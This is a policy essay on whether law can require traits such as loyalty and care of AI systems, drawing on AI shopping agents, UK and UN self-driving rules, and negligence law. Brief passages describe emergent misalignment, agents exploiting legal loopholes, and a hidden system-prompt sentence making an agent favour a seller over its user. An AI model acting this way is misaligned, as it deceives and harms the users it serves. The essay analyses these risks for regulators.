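# Can Regulation Require Character Traits of AI Systems Rather Than Specific Behaviors?

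## What it means for a law to require a trait

A trait requirement is a legal demand that a person, company or machine have a lasting tendency, such as carefulness or loyalty, rather than perform or avoid a specific act. Courts have enforced such requirements against people for centuries. Motorists must take care, trustees must be loyal, and parties to a contract must act in good faith. Legislators and regulators are now writing similar words into the rules for artificial intelligence (AI). British law on self-driving cars refers to careful and competent driving, and US federal policy on language models refers to truth-seeking. The EU's code of practice for large AI models covers their "propensities", meaning how they tend to behave rather than what they can do.

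### Traits and lists of acts

A trait, or disposition, is a lasting tendency to act in a certain way across many situations, including untested ones. *The importance of AI character* (MacAskill and Davidson, 2026) similarly defines character as "a set of stable behavioural dispositions". Under this definition, an AI's character need not resemble a human's, and even an AI that rigidly follows a fixed set of rules has one.

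Policy writers sometimes use "personality" in a different sense. In *Concepts in AI Governance*, Berrick and Gray (2025) use it to mean a chatbot's human-like manner, which might be friendly, concise or humorous. A chatbot with a friendly manner can still cheat its user.

A behavior rule is a legal requirement that names an act someone must do or avoid, so an inspector can check compliance by looking at the act. Even a long list of behavior rules does not add up to a trait. Suppose a legislature lists a thousand situations and the right act in each. Two systems can comply in all thousand and still act differently in a situation that isn't listed. Adding that situation to the list leaves others uncovered. A broader rule, such as "never favor a seller over the user," does cover unlisted situations, but only because it describes a tendency instead of naming an act. A single violation also does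 not prove that the trait is absent, just as missing one stop sign does not prove that a driver is careless.

### One shopping agent under three laws

An AI agent is a system that takes actions for a user, such as buying or negotiating, rather than only answering questions. Suppose one buys household goods, and a kettle seller pays the agent's maker 5 percent of every sale. A legislature could write a behavior rule ("disclose any commission"), an outcome requirement ("no user shall pay more than the best available price") or a trait requirement ("be loyal to the user").

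The disclosure rule works well as long as the seller pays the AI's maker by commission, because a clerk can check whether the notice appeared on the screen. But the seller can instead buy a large yearly advertising package from the maker, with both sides understanding that the seller's kettles will come up more often. Since no payment is tied to a particular sale, the maker has no commission to disclose. If the legislature extends the rule to advertising contracts, the seller can switch to offering the maker cheap loans.

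Under the price requirement, it doesn't matter how the money moves. If a user paid $48 for a kettle that another shop sells for $40, the agent's maker has broken the law. But it is hard to define what counts as the same purchase. If the law means the best price for the chosen model of kettle, the agent can legally steer every user to the sponsor's worst kettle, as long as that kettle costs the same everywhere. If it means the best price for any kettle, an honest agent breaks the law by recommending a more expensive kettle to a user who asked for a quiet one.

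The loyalty requirement covers the advertising package, the cheap loan and any other inducement a seller might devise, because it concerns whose interests the agent serves. However, disloyalty is hard to prove. A $40 kettle bought by a loyal agent and one bought by a disloyal agent look identical on the receipt, so a regulator needs a test of loyalty that goes beyond the single purchase. The word "loyal" also leaves the maker unsure whether it may take an equal commission from every seller or show a labeled advertisement beside the answer.

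Sellers can already reach AI agents in ways that a commission rule would not cover. In November 2026, *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) surveyed servers that supply tools to AI agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting the two. Advertising was rare, with evidence of it at 579 of 101,363 open server addresses. But of the 6,499 ads examined, only 9.3 percent carried an explicit sponsored label, and 42.2 percent had none of the five disclosure elements that US and EU guidance calls for. The tool's operator often inserts the ad, so a duty on the agent's maker to disclose its own commissions would not cover the payment. Disclosure law also assumes that a person sees the label, but here the label is text in the model's input, and the user learns of it only if the model repeats it.

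Some paid influence leaves nothing to label. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, distinguish four levels of it: naming a product, framing the information around it, steering the user toward an action, and shaping the user's preferences over time. They define the influence as a difference between two probabilities:

P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c)

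Here x is the product that the system recommends or selects, u the user's preferences, c the situation, and π the commercial intervention. The first term is the chance of x with the intervention, and the second is the chance without it. The difference can be large even when the answer contains no advertisement. As of May 2026, ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot labeled their ads and kept them separate from the answer, and Qiu and Mei describe the evidence on the deeper levels as fragmentary.

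*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) examines how even an agent's questions can influence a shopper. If only the sponsor makes steel kettles, an agent that asks "would you like a steel one?" has tilted the choice before recommending anything. The paper's own test is synthetic and involved no human shoppers, but it describes two experiments by Salvi and colleagues with 2,012 human participants. Persuasion in conversation led far more people to pick randomly sponsored e-books than ordinary search placement did. Yet the researchers found no significant decline when they measured whether people would rather keep the book or take a dollar. Some people may still have lost out, but the result suggests that a law that applies only after a measurable loss may not apply even where an agent has plainly been working for the seller.

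### Standards, conduct and motive

A legislature settles the content of a behavior rule when it writes the rule. A standard, such as "reasonable care", is a general legal requirement whose content a court or regulator settles when applying it. A speed limit of 50 kilometers an hour is a rule, and a duty to drive at a speed safe for the conditions is a standard. Lawmakers choose between the two partly on cost, and no set of rules they write is ever complete. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) say one strength of legal systems is that they accept this incompleteness and maintain institutions for applying general rules to new circumstances.

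Trait requirements nearly always take the form of standards, but a standard need not require a trait. A court can apply a standard to a single act without considering what the person is usually like.

Standards also differ in whether the actor's state of mind matters. An objective standard compares conduct with a benchmark, regardless of what the actor was thinking, while a subjective standard depends on what the actor knew or intended. An English court had to choose between them in 1837, after a man built a haystack near his neighbor's cottages. People warned him over five weeks that it was dangerous, but he said he would chance it. The haystack caught fire, and the fire destroyed two cottages. His lawyers argued that he had honestly followed his own best judgment. The court applied the objective standard, holding him to the caution of a prudent man however poor his own judgment was.

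That prudent man is now called the reasonable person, the imagined careful person against whom negligence law measures conduct. Motive and habit are not part of the test, so a habitually reckless driver who drives well on the day of the crash has not been negligent. The duty of care is the obligation to take reasonable care not to harm others, or to act with due skill for them. Although "careful" describes a trait, a court that enforces this duty usually examines acts.

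Loyalty is more demanding. A fiduciary holds power over another's affairs and must use it for that person's benefit. The duty of loyalty forbids the fiduciary to put its own or a third party's interests first, and a breach can depend on conduct or motive. A trustee who sells trust property to himself can breach the duty even at a fair price and with good intentions, and a trustee with no such conflict can breach it by using a power for the wrong purpose. Good faith means honestly pursuing the purpose for which someone gave a power or made a contract. It depends mainly on motive, though in contract cases courts often consider fair dealing as well.

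Tests of motive are poorly suited to software. Kolt and colleagues warn that human concepts such as intent are not necessarily appropriate for AI systems. A lawmaker can avoid this problem by examining the company instead. Lange (2026) argues in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* that the developer, who controls an assistant's behavior and memory, owes the user loyalty, care, good faith and candor, even if the user isn't harmed. If Lange is right, the kettle seller's advertising package is a problem even if no user has bought a bad kettle.

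### Why the question arises for language models

Engineers do not write a language model's responses one by one. They train the model on examples, and the effects of training spread beyond the examples. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) studies this with fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller and narrower set of data. Fine-tuning on medical questions, for example, can change how often a model gives unsafe answers about home repairs. The two rates move together in a regular way:

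probit(rate on repair questions) ≈ a + b × probit(rate on medical questions)

The probit function stretches percentages near 0 and 100 so that the relation becomes a straight line. For a given pair of subjects, the line's coefficients, a and b, stay largely the same across model families and sizes, provided the training adjusts every layer. A regularity like this makes it sensible to speak of a trait in a machine, because behavior on one subject gives information about behavior on another.

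But models can behave similarly even when the effects of their training have spread very differently. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) compares models trained to play a character with models that became broadly harmful after narrow training, an effect known as emergent misalignment. It measures which statements each model internally represents as true. These representations barely changed in the role-playing models, even though they spoke fluently in character. In the misaligned models, they changed broadly, well beyond the harmful subject of the training. A regulator who sees only a sample of answers could easily mistake one kind of model for the other.

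*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the character that Anthropic intends for its model Claude. It grants that clear rules are more predictable, make violations easier to identify and are harder for a manipulative user to get around. But it generally favors cultivating judgment, because rules often fail to anticipate a situation and training on a narrow rule can instill a broad trait. For example, a model trained always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even when this does not serve the person, may generalize to being the kind of entity that cares more about covering itself than about the user. If this is right, legislators have a reason for caution even with behavior rules, because a company that trains its model to follow such a rule may change the model's character in ways nobody intended.

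In *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic says it aims for Claude to be "a good, wise, and virtuous agent". An article in Lawfare counts only seven absolute prohibitions in the constitution, against at least fourteen values for Claude to weigh. *Does Anthropic's Constitution Really Capture Virtue Ethics?* disputes that this amounts to character in the philosophers' sense, because the method still starts from individual principles and evaluations of individual acts. The objection has some force as philosophy, but it matters less for law, where a lasting tendency is enough however the company produced it.

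OpenAI relies more on explicit rules. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company's public specification combines hard rules, which no user can override, with defaults that users can change. But OpenAI concedes that a written text cannot anticipate every case and that training cannot cover all possible behaviors. It expects trust in more autonomous systems to depend increasingly on "broader skills and dispositions", such as avoiding bad surprises and communicating uncertainty well.

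Regulators face the same limit with less information. An article in Fortune (2026) asks how anyone certifying a system could predict what it might do with a tool that did not yet exist. A capable agent might also find the gaps in a rule on its own. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* raises this objection to the institute's earlier proposal that government AI systems be built to follow the law, because a system that exploits a loophole is still following the law. In the kettle example, an agent trained to raise revenue within a disclosure rule might find the evasion without anyone at the company thinking of it.

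### Who owes the duty

"The agent must be loyal" can mean three things in a statute. The statute may require a company to supply a system that has the trait. It may require the company only to take reasonable steps toward that trait in training, testing and monitoring. Or it may place the duty on the system itself.

Suppose the shopping agent begins to favor one seller after an update that its maker had tested thoroughly. Under a duty to supply, the maker is in breach, and its diligence is no defense. Under a duty to try, the maker has probably complied, and the regulator would examine test records and staff decisions more than the agent itself. OpenAI has published a voluntary promise close to this second kind, saying it intends to optimize responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue. Such a promise concerns the company's aims in training, so nobody can confirm it by reading one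 answer.

If the law placed a duty on an AI system, the system itself would be the wrongdoer when it breached that duty. Kolt and colleagues note that AI systems, unlike corporations, are not currently legal actors, and that lawmakers may need to change this to impose obligations on them. A system with no property also could not pay a fine or compensate the user. Companies can still design a system to behave as though the law applied to it, which Kolt and colleagues call legal alignment, but this is an engineering goal and does not place a legal duty on the system.

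Nearly all existing law places the duty on a company, either to supply a system that has the required trait or to try to. California's and New York's statutes on the most advanced models go some way toward treating a model as an actor. The risks they cover include conduct by a model that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it, but the statutes place the obligations on developers.

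A legislature must still decide whether the requirement applies to the developer, which trains the model, or the deployer, which offers it to users in a product. Sometimes one firm does both. MacAskill and Davidson treat the software around the model as part of an AI's character. That software includes the system prompt, the instructions a company gives the model before the user types anything. A developer could therefore deliver a model that reliably puts users first, and a shop could make it disloyal by adding one hidden sentence to the system prompt telling it to recommend the shop's own brand.

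## Self-driving cars and the careful and competent driver

Road traffic law has gone furthest in requiring traits of machines. Britain already judges human motorists against a "careful and competent" driver, which the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles* (2026) describes as the legal benchmark for safe driving. Parliament applied the phrase to self-driving cars in 2024, and a United Nations forum put almost the same words into a global regulation in June 2026. Officials now have to work out what the phrase means for a car. An older UN regulation defines the careful driver with a set of equations.

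### What the two laws require

Under the UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the transport secretary may authorize a vehicle to drive itself only if it passes a "self-driving test". The vehicle must be able to travel safely and legally with nobody monitoring the road. The Act defines "safely" only as "to an acceptably safe standard", so section 2 requires the transport secretary to write a statement of safety principles. These principles must aim to make the safety of authorized vehicles "equivalent to, or higher than, that of careful and competent human drivers", and to make Britain's roads safer than they would be without these vehicles.

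The phrase therefore binds the minister who writes the principles and applies to the car only through those principles. A company, the "authorised self-driving entity", has general responsibility for ensuring that the car continues to pass the test. This responsibility is closer to a duty to supply a careful car than to a duty to try to supply one.

Parliament also added a behavior rule to the trait requirement. The minister can suspend or withdraw a car's authorization if the car no longer passes the test or if it has committed a traffic infraction. An official who cannot prove that a car has become careless can therefore still act if it ran a red light. Both Houses must approve the statement of principles, and the minister cannot authorize any vehicle until the statement takes effect. As of June 2026, these sections of the Act were not yet in force.

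UN Regulation No. 185 covers type approval, in which an authority approves a vehicle model before it goes on sale. The draft requires, as a "general concept", that an automated driving system's safety be "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver". This wording appears in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), the consultation paper on the British principles. Canada, China, the EU, Japan, the UK and the US support the regulation, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*. UN News expected it to enter into force about a month after adoption, while *Automated vehicles* gives early 2027.

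Both laws set an objective standard, so nobody has to look for a motive in the software. The benchmark is difficult to define because no one has ever had to specify in advance how a careful driver behaves.

### Three candidates and no agreed definition

The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform, reviewed the law on automated vehicles over four years. As the Department for Transport recounts, they proposed three possible standards:

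- as safe as a competent and careful human driver
- as safe as a human driver who does not cause a fault accident
- safer, overall, than the average human driver

The standards differ when, for example, a car approaches a van parked outside a school. A careful driver slows down because a child might run out. A driver who only avoids being at fault might keep driving at the speed limit, expecting to escape blame if a child did run out. A comparison with the average driver is based on crashes over a long period rather than on how the car approaches this van, so a car that drove badly near schools could pass by doing very well on motorways.

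Everyone who responded to the Law Commissions agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they were otherwise divided. The Commissions recommended letting the transport secretary choose the standard. The previous government then proposed the careful and competent driver standard, which 56 percent of respondents to its plans favored and 39 percent opposed. Many asked what a careful and competent driver was.

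The present government put that question to the public between June and September 2025. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a second paper with the same main title, summarizes the 80 responses, 65 of them from organizations. No clear definition emerged from the responses. Most respondents described behavior, such as braking smoothly, anticipating hazards, obeying the Highway Code and adjusting to the weather. Some added tasks outside driving itself, such as checking seatbelts, planning the route and judging one's own fitness to drive.

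A small number of respondents thought that no definition was possible. They argued that the phrase means different things to different people, and that case law contains no absolute standard of careless or dangerous driving from which to derive a standard of careful driving. Courts have managed without a definition because they judge one incident at a time, after it has happened. A minister who authorizes a car has to judge it beforehand, for every road and condition that the authorization covers. Vagueness is therefore a more serious problem for authorization than for the courts.

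The department also commissioned six public workshops in three locations. Participants moderately supported the standard, and supported it more once they understood that it was higher than that of an average driver, but they often found its wording ambiguous. They too described careful driving as a set of behaviors and seldom mentioned statistics. One participant suggested the advanced driving exam as a benchmark, and others liked the idea.

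Some respondents to the call for evidence thought the standard too low for a machine that never gets tired or drunk. Parliament's wording, "or higher", would have allowed a stricter one. The Department for Transport decided against it, partly because nobody had defined "higher than careful and competent" and most of the behaviors people suggested for it were ones they had also suggested for "careful and competent". It also worried that Britain would demand more than Regulation No. 185, delaying cars that might save lives. The department does cite a DG Cities report that found a higher standard could significantly increase public support.

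### Ten principles

Roads minister Simon Lightwood told Parliament about the draft on June 17, 2026, in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* (Lightwood, 2026). Officials had sorted the behaviors into five themes: vehicle control, hazards, traffic rules, other road users and road conditions. They turned these into principles and added some that apply only to machines. In brief, the ten principles in the Department for Transport's draft ask a self-driving vehicle to:

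1. obey traffic law and the Highway Code
2. stay under control at all times
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards
4. adapt to the road and the weather
5. behave predictably
6. improve road safety for everyone
7. interact safely with other road users, especially those most at risk
8. interact safely with the emergency services
9. drive itself only within the limits of its design
10. suit the territory where it will operate

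Only the first comes close to a behavior rule, and even the Highway Code leaves much to judgment. An examiner would have to interpret "timely and contextually appropriate action", in the third, much as a court interprets reasonable care. The seventh includes "being considerate" around pedestrians, cyclists and children, which is another trait. The sixth is an outcome that no inspector could observe in a single car. The draft gives an examiner more to look for than the original phrase does, but the examiner would still have to use judgment at nearly every point.

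It also depends on the department's assumption that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the vehicles together will be as safe as such drivers. This is reasonable for people, because someone who drives smoothly and watches for hazards is probably also good at recognizing a pedestrian. But a car's software could drive well for months and still fail to recognize a person pushing a bicycle, and every car running that software would have the same fault. The Department for Transport reports that respondents to the call for evidence raised a similar concern, that automated vehicles may vary less than people do and so might be consistently wrong in certain situations.

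The draft's version of careful driving is also narrower than the human trait. Some respondents counted checking seatbelts as part of careful driving, but the draft leaves passengers' seatbelts and wellbeing to other parts of the regulatory system. None of the ten principles clearly covers the care a taxi driver shows by noticing that a passenger has fallen ill.

### Why there is no numerical target

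A respondent to the call for evidence and a workshop participant both suggested that the law could set a numerical standard, such as a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have, or a record similar to that of the safest drivers. This would replace disputed wording with a measurable standard. The Department for Transport rejected the idea mainly because the minister has to decide before a car is on the road in large numbers, and collision figures exist only afterwards.

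The amount of driving needed is very large. Suppose careful drivers have one serious crash every 10 million miles, and a new fleet drives N miles without any. The chance that a fleet no safer than those drivers would be this lucky is:

P(no crash in N miles) = e^(−N / 10,000,000)

This probability falls below 5 percent only when N reaches about 30 million miles. A pilot of 100 cars that each drove 100 miles a day would need about eight years to drive that far. If the fleet had one serious crash along the way, the distance needed would rise to about 47 million miles.

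A target also needs a reliable benchmark. Danger varies with the type of road, and official statistics may not capture every collision. The data are weakest at the local level, where problems at some police forces have made regional figures unreliable, but a local pilot needs a local comparison.

The consultation paper cites research by the US company Waymo that covers 56.7 million miles driven up to January 2025 with no human behind the wheel. The research reports 85 percent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, 92 percent fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, and 82 percent fewer with cyclists and with motorcyclists. A separate study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles found 88 percent fewer claims for property damage and 92 percent fewer for bodily injury.

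These are strong results, but the department treats them as a comparison with the average driver, which includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Suppose that over the same distance, average drivers have 100 serious crashes and careful drivers have 40. A fleet with 60 would be better than average but fail the careful standard, while a fleet with 15, equivalent to Waymo's reduction, would meet both. Waymo's margin may be large enough that the choice of benchmark hardly matters, but an operator with a smaller margin could pass or fail depending on which drivers the regulator uses for comparison. The draft partly addresses this in its tenth principle, under which data on human drivers should represent British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding.

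The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) notes that operators base their safety claims on studies in US cities. Committee members were not convinced that the results would carry over to London's more complex roads. They also heard from Jeff Tumlin, who ran San Francisco's transportation agency when driverless cars arrived there and who questioned the safety claims themselves. A related question in negligence law is whether a low accident rate can excuse a particular accident.

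### Since the consultation closed

The consultation ended on September 9, 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's briefing *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). The next day ITS UK, the trade body for intelligent transport, published its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), which supports the draft as a "strong and sensible foundation". The government still has to bring a final statement before both Houses. The full regulatory framework is expected in late 2027, according to a summary of the Department for Transport's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses* (2026).

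Operators have been slow to remove human drivers. A separate permit scheme for driverless taxis opened in May 2026, but Popa (2026) reported in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that nobody had used it by early September. The cars that Uber and the British company Wayve run in London have private-hire licenses, which require a human driver. In October the London Assembly Transport Committee found that no fully driverless passenger service had started anywhere in Europe, though companies hoped to launch in London before the end of the year. Its members had heard about cars that hesitated or made unexpected maneuvers. They also wanted better plans for passengers who are assaulted or have a medical emergency, which is part of what the draft principles leave out.

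### The careful driver as a formula

International regulators had already quantified careful driving for one situation while Britain was still discussing what it meant. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), governs automated lane-keeping systems, which drive a car within its lane on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. Such a system must not cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". Under Annex 3, a collision is preventable if a simulated "competent and careful human driver" avoids it, in which case the automated system should avoid it too.

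The annex offers two such drivers as guidance. Both can respond to a problem only by braking, not by steering around it. Their settings for a cut-in, in which a slower car moves in from the next lane, are as follows.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a response | The other car's center moves more than 0.375 m from the center of its lane | The two cars' predicted paths conflict and the gap is shorter than a calculated safe distance |
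| Time to evaluate the risk | 0.4 s | No separate allowance |
| Delay before braking | 0.75 s | 0.75 s |
| Braking | 0.774 g (about 7.6 m/s²), reached in 0.6 s, and only if a collision is less than 2 s away | Up to 4 m/s² as a precaution, rising to 6 m/s² in an emergency |

Suppose an automated car is traveling at 30 meters per second (108 km/h). Another car is 24 meters ahead in the next lane, traveling at 20 meters per second, so the gap is closing at 10 meters per second. The second car begins to move sideways toward the automated car's lane at 1 meter per second, with its wheels 0.8 meters from the far edge of the lane line.

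Model 1 treats the first 0.375 meters of sideways movement as ordinary wandering. That movement takes 0.375 seconds, and the gap shrinks to 20.25 meters. The simulated driver then needs 0.4 seconds to evaluate the risk and 0.75 seconds to start braking, which reduces the gap by another 11.5 meters, to 8.75. Slowing to the other car's speed would use about 9.5 meters of the gap, including the distance lost in the 0.6 seconds the brakes take to reach full force. The simulated driver is therefore about 70 centimeters short and hits the other car at roughly 12 km/h. Under model 1, the crash is unpreventable, but it would have been preventable with a starting gap of about 24.7 meters or more.

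Model 2 responds as soon as the sideways movement puts the cars on conflicting paths. It compares the gap with two distances, each made up of the 7.5 meters lost during the 0.75-second delay and the distance needed to brake:

gentle braking is enough above 7.5 + 10² / (2 × 4) = 20 m

full braking is needed below 7.5 + 10² / (2 × 6) ≈ 15.8 m

The simulated driver begins braking gently when the gap is 24 meters. After the delay, 16.5 meters remain, and braking at 4 m/s² uses about 14.1 of them. That leaves more than 2 meters between the cars, and the margin is larger still because the driver brakes harder as the gap shrinks. The same crash is therefore preventable under model 2.

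The main text of the regulation contains a third test, which is binding. If the other car's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, the system must avoid a collision whenever:

time to collision > v / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

Here v is the closing speed, and the time to collision is measured when the other car's front wheel is 0.3 meters over the line. In the example, this happens after 1.1 seconds, when the gap is 13 meters and a collision is 1.3 seconds away. This exceeds the right-hand side, which is about 1.18 seconds. The system must therefore avoid the crash, even though the first of the regulation's two careful drivers could not.

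Small changes to the model's settings change which crashes count as preventable. Model 1 uses a reaction time of 1.15 seconds. According to the Department for Transport, respondents to the 2025 call for evidence mentioned 1.6 seconds as the reaction time that courts consider reasonable for human drivers. At 1.6 seconds, every crash with a starting gap below about 29 meters would count as unpreventable, and a slower automated system could pass. The test therefore depends on someone's judgment of how quickly a careful person reacts.

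### Testing the models on real near-crashes

The regulation's original models, from 2021, assumed that a driver either does nothing or brakes fully. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (Mattas, Albano and colleagues, 2022), written for the EU's Joint Research Centre, criticized this assumption. Defensive drivers ease off early to avoid emergencies, and a model that omits this habit classifies too many crashes as unpreventable. The researchers proposed model 2 to correct the problem, and regulators later added it to the annex. The criticism still applies to model 1, which assumes that the driver waits until a collision is less than two seconds away and then brakes hard.

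In *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) tested both models on 38 near-crashes from a US study that recorded the everyday driving of more than 3,000 volunteers. In each, a slower car had cut in abruptly and the driver had braked in time to avoid a crash. The researchers reconstructed the movements from video, replaced the driver's braking with a constant speed, and let each model take over. Without braking, 24 of the 38 events would have ended in a crash.

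Model 1 braked in 34 of the events. It braked later than the human in 27 of them, and the median delay across all 34 was half a second. It crashed in three events where the human drivers had avoided a crash. In all three, the other car had moved sideways quickly, and model 1 takes the same 1.15 seconds to react however urgent the situation is. Model 2 had no crashes. It braked earlier than the human in 28 of the 38 events, with a median lead of 0.7 seconds. In five events it braked more than two seconds earlier, and once it braked for a car still two lanes away.

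Olleja and colleagues conclude that model 1 is neither competent nor careful and that model 2 may be too careful. The finding about model 1 is more secure. Two thirds of the drivers in the sample were under 35, and the researchers think the group was probably average or worse. A careful driver should have done better than this group, but model 1 did worse. The sample makes the finding about model 2 less secure, because a careful driver should brake earlier than an average one, so some of model 2's earlier braking may be appropriate. However, Mattas and colleagues had themselves found that in everyday traffic model 2 often reacted to cars that never crossed the line.

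The sample is small, covers only one kind of event, and excludes cases in which the driver was distracted or swerved. The original study found most near-crashes by looking for harsh braking, so it probably missed drivers who noticed the danger early and slowed gently. Even so, three crashes are hard to excuse in a model meant to show what a careful person could have prevented. An approval authority that relies on model 1 can approve a car that crashes where ordinary drivers would not. Model 2 carries the opposite risk. A maker might have to prevent crashes that no person could, and might do it by building a car that brakes whenever a vehicle in the next lane drifts slightly.

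Better formulas may be possible. Olleja and colleagues suggest considering a Waymo model for future benchmarks. It simulates a driver who is unimpaired, has their eyes on the conflict, and responds when events depart from expectations.

### Formula, examiner or safety case

A formula is useful because two laboratories will get the same answer from it, and a manufacturer can calculate that answer before building the car. But the models in Regulation No. 157 cover just three situations: a car cutting in, a car pulling out to reveal an obstacle, and a car braking ahead. Nobody has written a formula for driving considerately around a child on a bicycle. A manufacturer could also tune its system for the three situations and neglect the rest.

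The Dutch vehicle authority, the RDW, is considering relying on an examiner's judgment instead. According to the Department for Transport, the RDW would define a careful and competent driver as someone who drives well enough to be accepted to train as a Dutch driving examiner. Assessors would then compare an automated lane-keeping system with that standard in several categories of driving. Two British agencies have similarly adapted the framework that driving examiners use, at first for commercial pilot schemes. This approach is close to what the workshop participants had in mind, and assessors can use it to judge far more than braking distances.

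A short driving test shows less about software than it does about a person. An examiner who passes a learner after less than an hour relies on what people have in common. Someone who copes with one busy roundabout will probably cope with the next, and will recognize a horse on the road even if none appeared in a lesson. The examiner can't assume the same of software, and might see an excellent drive yet learn nothing about the rare situation in which the system fails. A later software update could also change how the car drives, so the result might not stay valid for long.

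Regulation No. 185 relies mainly on a third method, the safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use. The manufacturer supports each claim in it with evidence from simulation, test tracks and public roads. UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) says that the regulation depends more on the safety case, the company's safety management and monitoring after launch than on strict tests with pass marks. A safety case can cover rare events that no examiner would see, and it can include formulas and examinations as evidence.

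A proposed amendment to UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would let manufacturers decide what counts as a careful and competent driver and have them explain how they determine and apply the concept. They could use a simulated reference driver, a set of behaviors or a combination, and the guidance would not presume any approach to be better than another. That leaves room for better models than the two in Annex 3. But an authority has to be able to recognize when a manufacturer's argument is thorough but unsound, even though the manufacturer knows the system far better. In the Department for Transport's call for evidence, critics said that the British plans relied too heavily on manufacturers' own safety cases, with too little independent scrutiny. They compared the plans unfavorably with the licensing of human drivers and the regulation of medicines.

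Monitoring after launch can correct some mistakes, because a car's record will eventually show if its safety case was too optimistic. Until then, two manufacturers could both satisfy Regulation No. 185 while using different models of a careful driver. If one used model 1 and the other model 2, a crash in the cut-in at 24 meters would count as unavoidable for the first company's car and as a failure for the second's.

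## Negligence law and the reasonable AI system

Unlike an approval authority, which judges a car before it goes on sale, a court gets involved after a crash, when an injured person seeks compensation. The usual claim is negligence, which means that the defendant's failure to take reasonable care caused someone harm. Negligence law covers almost any activity that might injure people, so it already applies to chatbots and household agents, for which no legislature has written a test like the careful and competent driver test. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan calls negligence the only kind of tort liability (liability for civil wrongs) that clearly applies to AI developers under existing US law.

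### What an injured person has to prove

Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, imagines an AI agent that controls the appliances in a house. While the resident is asleep, the agent turns on the electric stove, something nearby catches fire, and the resident suffers burns. To win a negligence claim against the developer, the resident must establish four things:

- **Duty:** the developer owed people in the resident's position reasonable care.
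- **Breach:** the developer took less care than that, perhaps by skipping a test.
- **Causation:** the missing care would have prevented the fire, and a fire is the sort of harm that made the omission careless.
- **Harm:** the resident suffered an injury that the law compensates.

In US courts, judges decide whether a duty exists. Juries usually decide whether the developer breached it and whether the harm was too remote from the breach. The developer wins if duty, breach, causation or harm is missing, so a careless company whose agent never harms anyone owes no damages.

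One way to decide breach is the Learned Hand test, named after the American judge who set it out in 1947. As Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, explains, a defendant is liable only if preventing the harm would have cost less than the harm it could expect:

B < P × L

B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L its size. Suppose a lock that stops the agent from using the stove at night costs $5 a year per household. Without it, one household in 10,000 has a fire each year, and a fire costs $200,000. The expected loss (PL) is $20 a year per household, which is more than the cost of the lock (B), so leaving it out is negligent. If the lock cost $50, leaving it out would not be negligent. The calculation covers one precaution and does not include the company's general character.

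As in the haystack case of 1837, negligence law holds people of poor judgment to the standard of a reasonable person. If the standard fell to match each person's abilities, the neighbors of foolish people would bear the losses their foolishness caused. The American Law Institute's 1934 summary of the law made exceptions for children and the insane, but not for people who were merely unwise.

In *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, Rane (2024) argues from the haystack case that a developer cannot excuse an accident by pointing out that everyone knows AI models are erratic, because a record of erratic behavior does not excuse a person either. Rane also stresses that the reasonable person is not the average person. For example, texting at the wheel is unreasonable even though average drivers occasionally do it.

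### The developer's care or the system's conduct

In the stove case, a jury could ask whether the developer tested the agent properly and whether the agent behaved as a sensible housekeeper would. The answers may differ, because a carefully tested agent can still do something stupid.

Rane argues for applying the standard to the model. AI models increasingly do things that people do, and the law already has a way of governing people who do them. Rane therefore wants researchers to aim for models that behave at least as reasonably as a person would in the same job, and to test for it. Researchers usually count a model's mistakes, but Rane thinks they should also ask whether people could understand and work around them. Suppose two medical chatbots each give one wrong answer in a thousand. One confuses two similar rashes, and the other tells a patient to drink bleach. Only the first makes the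 kind of mistake that a doctor might.

Rane acknowledges that the standard has limits. What counts as reasonable varies from place to place, so a US-built system that looks for poachers in aerial footage of an African park might flag a farmer protecting livestock. Rane also writes mainly for AI researchers, and a training goal does not determine who pays when a model falls short of it.

Some legal scholars would settle that by treating the model like an employee. Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for wrongs that its employees commit at work, so a developer would pay whenever its model was "negligent". Ramakrishnan thinks this leads to strange results. Suppose a chatbot tells a user that a poisonous mushroom is edible, and the user eats it. If the chatbot made up the answer, it resembles a careless professional. But if it relied on a faulty database that the developer had attached,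 it may have acted as reasonably as anyone could with that information. The developer would then escape vicarious liability even though it had supplied the database.

In another of Ramakrishnan's examples, a user shows signs of being suicidal while talking to one of a company's models. A week later, the user talks to a different model from the same company, which provides information that makes suicide easier. The second model may have had no evidence of the risk, but the company did, and it could have built a system to share that evidence between its models.

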